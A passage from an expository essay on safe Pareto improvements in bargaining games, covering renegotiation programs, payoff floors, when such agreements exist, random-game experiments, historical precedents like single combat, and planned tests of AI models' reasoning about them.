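Softening the crash in Chicken without adjusting the other payoffs had a similar effect. The theorem still holds, since each player does better by renegotiating than by insisting without renegotiation. But it doesn't compare the result with what would have happened if nobody had thought of renegotiation.

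### Counterparts that stay out

The argument for renegotiating also assumes that a player is certain a counterpart will treat the player's renegotiation program like the default program inside it whenever the two don't renegotiate. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider it implausible that anyone would punish a program for being willing to renegotiate when it acts no differently towards them than the default would.

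However, the flexible program in their example does this if read literally. It gives way only to a program whose code is exactly "always Slot 1". A renegotiation program with that default has different code, so the flexible program asks for Slot 2 and they clash. Since the flexible program can't renegotiate, both players get 0. If all flexible counterparts were like this, adding renegotiation would reduce Player 1's expected payoff from 1.8 to 0.4, because renegotiation would help only against unyielding counterparts.

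The assumption holds if the flexible program looks at the default inside the other program and yields to it. But Player 1 doesn't need to be certain of this. If a share x of flexible counterparts reacts to the exact code, renegotiating is worth 2.2 − 1.8x, which is at least 1.8 when x is at most 2/9, or about 22 percent. A player can tolerate some punishment, but how much depends on what it stands to gain.

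A programmer who only wanted to recognise one stubborn program would have produced the punishment by accident. Counterparts might also judge a player by whether it uses SPIs, and so treat a program worse for renegotiating even if it makes the same demands.

### Choosing among SPIs

Even if nobody bargains harder, the players may want different SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's variant of Chicken, a driver who expects to win has reason to hold out for the formula that leaves the winner with more. In the Scheduling Game, one player may want every clash to lead to slot 1 and the other to slot 2. Both rules improve on a clash, but if the players submit different ones, their programs go back to the clash.

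Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever SPI the others demand, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. This makes sense when a breakdown is terrible and the available SPIs differ little. If a clash lowered a player's payoff by 100 and the competing SPIs differed by 1, holding out for the better one would rarely be worth the risk. But in the Scheduling Game, a player who accepts the other's SPI gets 1 after a clash instead of 3.

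DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose that each player accept a set of fallbacks instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the defaults stand. They assume that the players can also reach intermediate payoffs, for instance through lotteries.

Player 1 could accept slot 1 and every outcome no better than slot 1 for either player, which means any outcome that gives Player 2 at most 1. Player 2 could likewise accept any outcome that gives Player 1 at most 1. The best outcome in both sets is then 1 each, so they meet in slot 3. Each player still keeps the chance of getting its favourite slot. If Player 2 had also accepted slot 1, the rule would have picked it, and Player 1 would have got 3.

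The players still have to coordinate on a selection rule, as they would on a programming language. But they have no reason to bargain over which one, because they can adjust their sets to reach the same outcome under any rule.

### The payoff floor

Each player gets 1 in slot 3, which is also the least it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Here the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. This pair of payoffs, 1 for each player, is called the Pareto meet minimum. Each player would get the same payoff by fully conceding to the other side's demand.

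A player who wants to guarantee the floor can't always add it to its set without risking a worse outcome. Suppose Player 1's set contains only outcomes worth at most 0.8 to Player 2, such as a lottery with an 80 percent chance of meeting in slot 1 and a 20 percent chance of no meeting. That lottery is worth 2.4 to Player 1 and 0.8 to Player 2. If Player 2 would accept both the lottery and slot 3, adding slot 3 could lead the selection rule to pick slot 3, and Player 1 would get 1 instead of 2.4. If Player 2 would accept only outcomes that leave Player 1 with at most 1, Player 1 would lose nothing by adding slot 3.

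The sets therefore have to depend on the other player's program. Each player first works out what the two programs would have agreed on. It then adds outcomes that give it at least its floor and at least what it would have received under that agreement. If the agreement would have left the other player below its own floor, these outcomes raise that player to the floor but no higher. With the lottery, Player 1 would keep at least 2.4 and allow Player 2's payoff to rise from 0.8 to 1.

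Player 1 might also consider accepting a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each player. But Player 2 gets only 1 if it concedes and accepts slot 1, so it would then have a reason to reject slot 1 to get the coin toss.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that whenever someone would end up below the floor, each player can make these additions to its program and expect to do at least as well as before. If everybody makes them, nobody ends up below the floor. The proof requires the earlier assumption about punishment, and it requires each player to be certain that others won't respond to the additions by withdrawing outcomes they would otherwise have accepted. The selection rule must also not make anybody worse off when outcomes that are at least as good for everybody are added.

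The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 1994 that players who talk before a game reach this floor if they know each other's strategies, but may miss it if their beliefs can be wrong. With conditional programs, players are guaranteed the floor even when their beliefs are wrong, provided those beliefs meet the assumptions.

### What the floor would mean on the road

In Kovařík's example, the efficient outcomes are the peaceful robbery, where the merchant and the bandits get 4 each, and an empty road, where the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get 0. The floor is therefore 4 for the merchant and 0 for the bandits. If the bandits make a demand and the caravan would resist, the caravan could instead hand over $1 for the bandits' food and burn $4 worth of goods.

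Burning the goods removes the merchant's reason to resist unarmed bandits. Under Kovařík's SPI, the merchant gets 9 from resisting and 4 from giving in. With this fallback, it gets 4 either way when the bandits make a demand. The bandits also get 0 from a refused demand, the same as from foraging, instead of −1.

The fallback gives the bandits a floor that protects them from the worst outcome of the meta-game, but they could still lose the 3 they used to get from robbery. Since the merchant no longer loses anything by standing firm, it might resist every demand in the hope that the bandits will leave the caravan alone. The bandits would then get 0 whether they came or not.

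Further rounds of renegotiation can't guarantee a higher floor either. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé construct a case in which each player thinks the other will eventually accept almost any terms, so each concedes only a tiny amount per round. If both players in the Scheduling Game conceded 0.01 per round for ten rounds, they would end with 1.1 each, whereas a coin toss would have given them 2 each.

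The guarantee is most valuable when a breakdown would be much worse than surrender. If two countries would each rather concede everything than fight a nuclear war, the guarantee rules out the war. It may do little for two firms whose legal fees are small compared with the money in dispute.

### Finnveden's objection

The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw in the proposed programs, and DiGiovanni accepts the criticism. The programs offer the floor to any counterpart that uses the same kind of set-based program, even one that has become more demanding because of the offer. Such a counterpart has little to lose by accepting fewer outcomes.

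Suppose the players in the Scheduling Game have clashed, and Player 2 is deciding which fallbacks to accept. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Player 1 would accept slot 2. Otherwise, Player 1 would accept nothing worse for itself than the coin toss. Suppose also that the selection rule picks the coin toss if Player 2 also accepts it. Player 2 then gets 2 by accepting the coin toss but expects only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 by holding out for slot 2, so it accepts the coin toss.

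Now Player 1 adds the floor to its set. Player 2 gets 1 instead of 0 if it holds out and fails, so holding out is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Player 2 therefore rejects the coin toss, contrary to the assumption that others won't withdraw outcomes in response. If Player 1 would have insisted on the coin toss, it gets 1 instead of 2, so adding the floor has made it worse off.

DiGiovanni proposes that Player 1 offer the floor only if Player 2's program doesn't bargain harder against players who offer it. A Player 2 that rejected the coin toss because of the offer would then lose the offer, and its expected payoff from holding out would return to 1.8. DiGiovanni thinks this repair looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works. Among other things, two programs that each test how the other would respond must eventually stop testing each other.

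The repair might also leave Player 2 another way to get the same result, which is to write a program that rejects the coin toss from everybody, whether or not they offer the floor. This program treats players who offer the floor no worse than others, so it would still qualify for the offer. If a share s of the players who insist on the coin toss also offer the floor, holding out is worth 1.8 + 0.4s to Player 2, which is more than 2 once s is above one half. The repair would stop Player 2 from singling out players who offer the floor, but Player 2 might still become tougher as the offer became common.

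### Who moves first, and what others can check

So far the players have submitted their programs at the same time. Suppose instead that Player 2 goes first and publicly commits to always picking slot 2, with no renegotiation. Player 1 then gets 1 by giving way and 0 by insisting, so it gives way and Player 2 gets 3. If Player 2 had also offered slot 3 as a fallback, Player 1 would get 1 either way. It might then insist out of spite, or to discourage others from making such demands. If it did, Player 2 would get 1 instead of 3.

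A player who can commit first may therefore prefer not to offer the floor. A slightly worse fallback would help. If Player 1 got only 0.9 after a clash, it would again do better by giving way, and a clash would still be less harmful than without the offer.

DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't depend on the players committing simultaneously, but wants to check this more carefully, since moving first changes the incentives. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might be able to respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. Player 1 could then respond differently to a Player 2 that had always wanted slot 2 than to one that insisted on it only because it expected a fallback.

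The results also require players to verify what a counterpart would have done in other circumstances. In a program game, Player 1 can read Player 2's code and work out how it would have responded to a different program, but a merchant can't do this with a bandit leader. Without this check, a counterpart might exploit an offer to renegotiate by raising its demands, and players couldn't enforce the conditional version of the floor.

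DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also assume that all players know each other's payoffs and enter the program game. They expect that they can extend the results to private information. But in the caravan example, who gained from the SPI depended on whether the bandits came to the road. The floor doesn't apply to players who stay away, and it gives no information about how many threateners will turn up.

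### Better than the default, but better than what else?

Oesterheld's justification gap is that a player might do even better with an option that is neither the default nor the SPI. DiGiovanni restates this in terms of Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, where the default is that the representatives play the true game. The SPI gives every principal at least as much as the true game would, however the representatives play. But a principal could instead instruct its representative to play some third game, and the SPI is not guaranteed to do better than that. For example, the merchant could order the caravan to resist unarmed bandits.

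The worries about taking part don't depend on a particular default. They would arise even if an SPI improved on every strategy the players might have used, since a player would still have to decide in advance whether to apply it.

Renegotiation programs aim to close the gap with an SPI that a player can add to any strategy, including the third option. In the Scheduling Game, suppose Player 1 would get 1.2 on average with its usual assistant and 1.5 with some SPI. Player 1 might reject that SPI because always picking slot 1 would get it 1.8. But if it can add renegotiation to that strategy too, and others don't punish it for doing so, it gets 2.2. Whichever program Player 1 considers best, a version that renegotiates is at least as good.

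Oesterheld recommends that a player adopt its surrogate goal before making other commitments. This might also help close the gap, because the player then only has to compare having the goal with not having it.

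## How often are such agreements available, and do people or AI systems use them?

Many games have no SPI for the players to sign. Whether a game has one depends on its payoffs and on which promises the players can make binding.

### A dispute over a seaway

In the token game for Chicken, the drivers paid each other according to the words they had written down. The simplest token games have no payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* gives an example in which two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part or the full seaway, including the other's territory, and can either announce its claim or send its navy. A country that claims everything while the other claims only the disputed part causes an international outcry and gets a payoff of −10. Neither would normally make the larger claim, so the remaining choice between announcing and sending the navy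 is a version of Chicken.

| | Announce | Send navy |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Send navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country expects to win and get 5, they can't agree on a single outcome, because no outcome gives both more than 3.5. But they can agree on a token game that turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

| | "Announce" | "Navy" |
|---|---|---|
| "Announce" | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
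| "Navy" | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

The improvement comes from claims that neither country would normally make. If both claim the full seaway but only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. The total is 7, compared with 5 when one country wins the ordinary dispute. So if the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announce", a public lottery gives the 8 to the first country with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. On average, the first gets 5 and the second gets 2. If both write "navy", a coin toss decides between a war over the disputed part and joint control.

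The countries can play this game themselves, without representatives whose instructions the other side would have to check.

### What rules an SPI out

A token game must apply one formula, m·v + b, to all of a player's payoffs. An outcome is ordinary here if it remains after the players strike out dominated actions. If an ordinary outcome is efficient, the formulas must leave both its payoffs unchanged, as in the game where the bandits could farm. Two such outcomes with different payoffs fix each player's formula at two points, and because the formula is a straight line, it must then leave all of that player's payoffs unchanged. Plain Chicken has no SPI of this kind because both outcomes in which one driver dares and the other swerves are efficient.

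*Promises Made, Promises Kept* gives the full condition for when a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) exists between two players. If no ordinary outcome is efficient, an SPI exists. If exactly one of several ordinary payoff pairs is efficient, an SPI exists when that pair gives each player either its highest or its lowest ordinary payoff. If this is true of only one player, only that player can gain, and only if the players can raise its other payoffs without changing the opponent's.

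Sauerberg and Oesterheld then give the players three further powers, the first of which is to destroy some of their own payoff. In their example, the only efficient ordinary outcome gives Player 1 its maximum of 6. The SPI moves all of Player 1's payoffs halfway towards 6 and leaves Player 2's alone, so an outcome worth 4 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2 has to become 5 and 0. The players can't reach 5 and 0 directly, so they play for 5 each and Player 2 destroys its 5. Player 2 is no worse off than before, and keeping the 5 would have changed its incentives in the token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that when two players need this power to get any SPI, only one of them can gain.

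The second power is the ability to pay each other. Players who can divide a total however they like can improve on any outcome that doesn't have the largest total in the game. An SPI therefore exists if ordinary play never reaches that total. If it does, an SPI still exists as long as some player's payoff varies across ordinary outcomes but is always at its highest, or always at its lowest, in those with the largest total.

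Suppose Player 1 in Chicken gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while the other driver swerves. That outcome now has the largest total, 7. If Player 2 should win according to the words, the drivers still let Player 1 dare, and Player 1 hands over 4. They end up with 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5. Each of Player 1's payoffs v becomes 0.8v + 1.2, while Player 2's don't change. No action in this game is dominated, so most earlier methods would have found no improvement.

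But Player 2 has no reason of its own to sign. If Player 1 offered a fee, it would get less than 6 whenever it won, so the agreement would no longer be safe. The ambush has the same problem, because a token game with payments could help the merchant but never the bandits, whether or not they can farm. Kovařík's agreement helps the bandits only because the representatives respond to payoffs that aren't the real ones.

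### Selling a claim on the crash

Payments don't help in ordinary Chicken, because the drivers' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's third power is to make a contract with an outsider. The drivers promise never to crash. If both write "dare", they choose an outcome worth 6 in total, pay 24 to whoever holds the contract, and divide the resulting loss so that each ends up with −9, as in a real crash. They sell the contract beforehand and split the price.

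If the buyer expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6, the contract pays out once in 36 games and is worth 2/3. Each driver then gains 1/3 in every outcome, so their incentives don't change. Their combined expected payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. This is like insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum first and pay if both dare.

With a willing buyer, such an SPI exists unless every ordinary outcome already has the largest total payoff in the game. But the buyer profits from a clash, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that the buyer can't influence how the drivers play. The drivers must also make no other commitments before the sale, since a driver already committed to daring would raise the price. And they mustn't learn the price until afterwards, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thought a clash was. If no outsider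 will assign probabilities, two separate pairs of players could swap contracts.

The ability to prove what one would have done without any agreement is even stronger. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows that if all players can do this and jointly commit to act on it, an SPI exists whenever ordinary play can lead to an inefficient outcome. A player might do this by announcing that it will follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. As Kovařík objected, the merchant may have no way to do it.

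### How often random games have an SPI

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested most of these methods on 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each method, they recorded whether an SPI existed and how much the best one raised the players' combined payoff, treating all ordinary outcomes as equally likely.

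| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain | Average gain in combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 0.044 |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, destroying payoffs | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 0.151 |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 0.042 |
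| New goals, with copied actions | 7.4% | 0% | 0.048 |
| New goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 0.053 |

The first two rows cover the simple SPIs described earlier. The last three cover SPIs that use instructions like those of the two parliaments. Copying an action lets the representatives treat the copies as different choices with different payoffs.

The averages appear to count games without an SPI as zero. If so, the average gain in games that have one is about 0.33 for token games with payments and 0.51 for plain token games, where the combined payoff can range from 0 to 2. Payments therefore make SPIs available in many more games, but the typical gain is smaller.

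Token games with payments yield an SPI in far more games than any other method, but in 71 percent of those games one player can't gain, as in the lopsided Chicken. They let both players gain in only 13.3 percent of all games, compared with 10.1 percent if the players simply agree on one outcome and a payment. Token games without payments also add little. They yield an SPI in 9 percent of all games, but most of these (7.5 percent of all games) are games where the players could simply have agreed on one outcome.

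The figures depend on the choice of games. Most of the methods need dominated actions, which larger random games seldom have. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions that a random mixture of other actions beats, plain token games allowed an SPI in 13.5 percent of games and token games with payments in 51.6 percent. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution gave similar results. Real conflicts probably offer SPIs more often than random games do, because they often have an outcome that is terrible for everybody, such as war, and milder versions of it that nobody would normally choose. The experiments left out contracts with outsiders. By the theorem, such contracts would allow an SPI in practically every random game with more than one ordinary outcome, if a buyer could be found.

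These results measure how often such agreements are available, assuming that the players can make every promise a method needs and can pay any amount without loss. Nobody in the experiments had to decide whether to sign one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld estimated how much the players would disagree over which SPI to use. When both players can gain from giving their representatives new goals, they have the same favourite about 97 percent of the time. With payments in a token game, this falls to 37 percent. In the remaining games, a player who accepts the other's favourite gets on average only 9 percent of the most it could gain from any SPI, while the Nash bargaining solution would give each player about 62 percent. Payments in a token game therefore make SPIs available most often, but also create the most disagreement over which one to use. The estimate assumes that each player knows what every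 SPI is worth to the other. Real players may not know this, which would make bargaining harder still.

### Why don't people seem to use them?

Kovařík objected that if SPIs work for AI systems, they should already work to some extent for people, who can partly read each other's intentions and use contracts and money to make some promises binding. Yet he could think of no clear case of people deliberately using one, even in lawsuits, business and politics, where the stakes are high and people plan carefully.

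He suggested that people may use SPIs without noticing. For example, two people may shout at each other without using their fists, or have a fistfight without trying to kill each other. But he added that he might refrain from hitting people only because of the police or his reputation. Also, a milder fight is an SPI only if it leaves nobody worse off than the more violent one would have, and somebody who would have won with fists may lose a shouting match.

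A better candidate is an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. Alice, a contract lawyer, can hide loopholes in the fine print of a contract with Bob, so Bob insists on a simple contract that suits neither of them well. Alice promises their mutual friends that she won't use loopholes, and Bob then accepts a more flexible contract. This raises each person's payoff by exactly 1 however they divide the deal, so it gives neither a new reason to demand more. The example is invented, but people often make promises like this, and their friends can punish them for breaking them.

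Another answer is that people and institutions can't commit firmly enough, as in Kovařík's example of a head of state whose colleagues might stage a coup. This explains the lack of agreements about war better than the lack of agreements about money, which courts enforce. For business, Kovařík pointed to antitrust law. Two firms in a price war would both gain by ending it, but their customers would lose, and most countries forbid such deals. An SPI protects only the players, so Kovařík warned that firms could misuse the idea. Antitrust law doesn't explain why firms still attack each other in advertisements, which he thought they might all be happy to stop.

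Kovařík's last answer is that many uses of SPIs involve blackmail. A victim and blackmailer who sign an agreement about how threats are made both admit to taking part in something illegal or shameful. He said that SPIs might well be common in lawsuits and politics, but that he didn't know enough about either to tell.

The random games suggest another explanation. If real disputes were like them, both sides could gain from a token game with payments in about one dispute in eight. In about one dispute in twenty, they would also agree on which token game to use.

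### Champions and coups

DiGiovanni names two historical precedents, single combat and "counting coup", and plans to discuss how they differ from SPIs. In single combat, champions fight so that their armies don't have to. The ancient stories about it show that whether this works depends heavily on what the losing side can still do.

Herodotus describes a dispute between Sparta and Argos over the district of Thyrea in the sixth century BC. They agreed that 300 men from each side would fight for it, and the rest of both armies withdrew so that they wouldn't be tempted to help. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives ran home to report their victory, while the Spartan stayed and stripped the enemy dead. The next day both sides claimed to have won, Argos because it had more survivors and Sparta because its man had held the field. They then fought a full battle with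 heavy losses, which Sparta won. The two sides hadn't settled what counted as winning the first fight, and both still had their armies.

In Livy's story of the Horatii and Curiatii, which is probably legend, Rome and Alba Longa each sent three brothers to fight and agreed that the winner's city would rule the other. The only survivor was a Roman, so Alba submitted. But Alba's leader soon encouraged Rome's neighbours to go to war with Rome, then held his troops back from the battle to see who would win, and Rome destroyed Alba in response.

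A losing side might go back on its word if it expects to gain more from war than from honouring the result. Suppose the land is worth 10 and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 4. The side whose champion lost gets nothing by honouring the result. If it goes to war with a chance p of winning, it expects 10p − 4, so it fights whenever it thinks p is above 40 percent. If the armies were evenly matched, whichever side's champion lost would go to war, unless breaking the oath also carried a penalty.

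Single combat also isn't an SPI, because a city with the stronger army may have the weaker champion and so do worse than it would in a war. The duel resembles the coin toss that a confident driver turns down in Chicken. DiGiovanni's simulated war is meant to avoid this problem by giving each side the result that its real forces would have achieved.

Among peoples of the North American Great Plains, warriors won honour by counting coup, which meant touching an enemy with a hand or a stick. George Bird Grinnell, who wrote about the Cheyenne in the early twentieth century, reported that they considered it bravest to touch an unhurt enemy and leave him alive. The custom made a less deadly act worth more than a killing. But the touch didn't oblige the other man to give up anything, such as land or horses, and he could go on fighting. Counting coup is therefore closer to a change in what warriors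 valued than to an agreement about how to settle a dispute. Like the restraint of fighting animals, it existed alongside real violence, and warriors in the same wars also killed people and counted coups on the dead.

### Testing AI models

Oesterheld and colleagues showed in experiments that developers can get a language model to treat surrogate threats much like ordinary ones, but they didn't test whether a model would choose to use an SPI. DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk includes plans for tests closer to this question. These would look for clear mistakes rather than a particular bargaining style.

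Some of the planned tests check whether a model recommends a commitment that rules out an SPI, perhaps because a user asked for that commitment, or fails to suggest an SPI where it would obviously help. Others check how models reason. A model might misjudge whether something meets a given definition of an SPI, reject an SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives, or treat a disputed question as settled. It might also make a high-stakes commitment without first looking into alternatives, even though it had the time and tools to do so.

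The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. Later tests would use richer settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether giving a model reading material on SPIs improves its behaviour.

The agenda links to one preliminary example, which isn't enough to tell how common such mistakes are. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doubts that results from today's models will reliably apply to later ones.

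Even so, DiGiovanni expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will "likely" use SPIs "by default". The agenda gives no probability or test result to support this judgement. DiGiovanni also calls this outcome "arguably not overwhelmingly likely" and gives several reasons for doubt. AI systems or the people supervising them might rule SPIs out by mistake. Systems that become more capable in general may not learn to think carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. And even if SPIs remain possible, perhaps nobody will put them in place before a conflict starts.

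### Promises made too early

DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways early decisions could rule out SPIs. The parties might still be able to carry out an SPI but no longer want to, for instance because one side has trained its system to demand more. Or an early system might bind its successors in a way that makes an SPI impossible.

The seaway shows how the second could happen. If one country passes a law that its navy must always occupy the disputed water, it can no longer agree to the token game, which sometimes requires it to keep its ships at home. If the other country learns of the law in time, it gives way and gets 0, while the first gets 5. If both countries pass such laws before learning of the other's, they go to war and get −10 each.

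The first country could have been just as stubborn without losing the agreement. Its law could require it to write "navy" in any token game and to send its ships only if there is no such game. The other country would still give way, because it would get 2 by writing "announce" and −4 by writing "navy", and the first country would still get 5. If both countries had passed such a law, they would get −4 each instead of −10. Here the first country does no worse by allowing for the agreement, as long as the other doesn't become bolder because a clash is now less damaging.

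DiGiovanni hopes to find low-effort precautions of this kind and collect them in a checklist for developers and AI systems. Another suggestion is to include good material about SPIs in training data. But a checklist may not help much if the main danger is a race to commit first, and it may be unnecessary if knowing about SPIs would be enough for people and AI systems to avoid the mistakes. DiGiovanni also warns that training meant to keep SPIs possible could have large, harmful side effects on a system's other behavior.

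Early choices can matter even if they aren't binding. An AI system's views on decision theory may affect whether it wants to use SPIs, and DiGiovanni notes that such views don't correct themselves. A system that reasons badly about commitments may see no reason to change, and its successors could inherit its way of reasoning.
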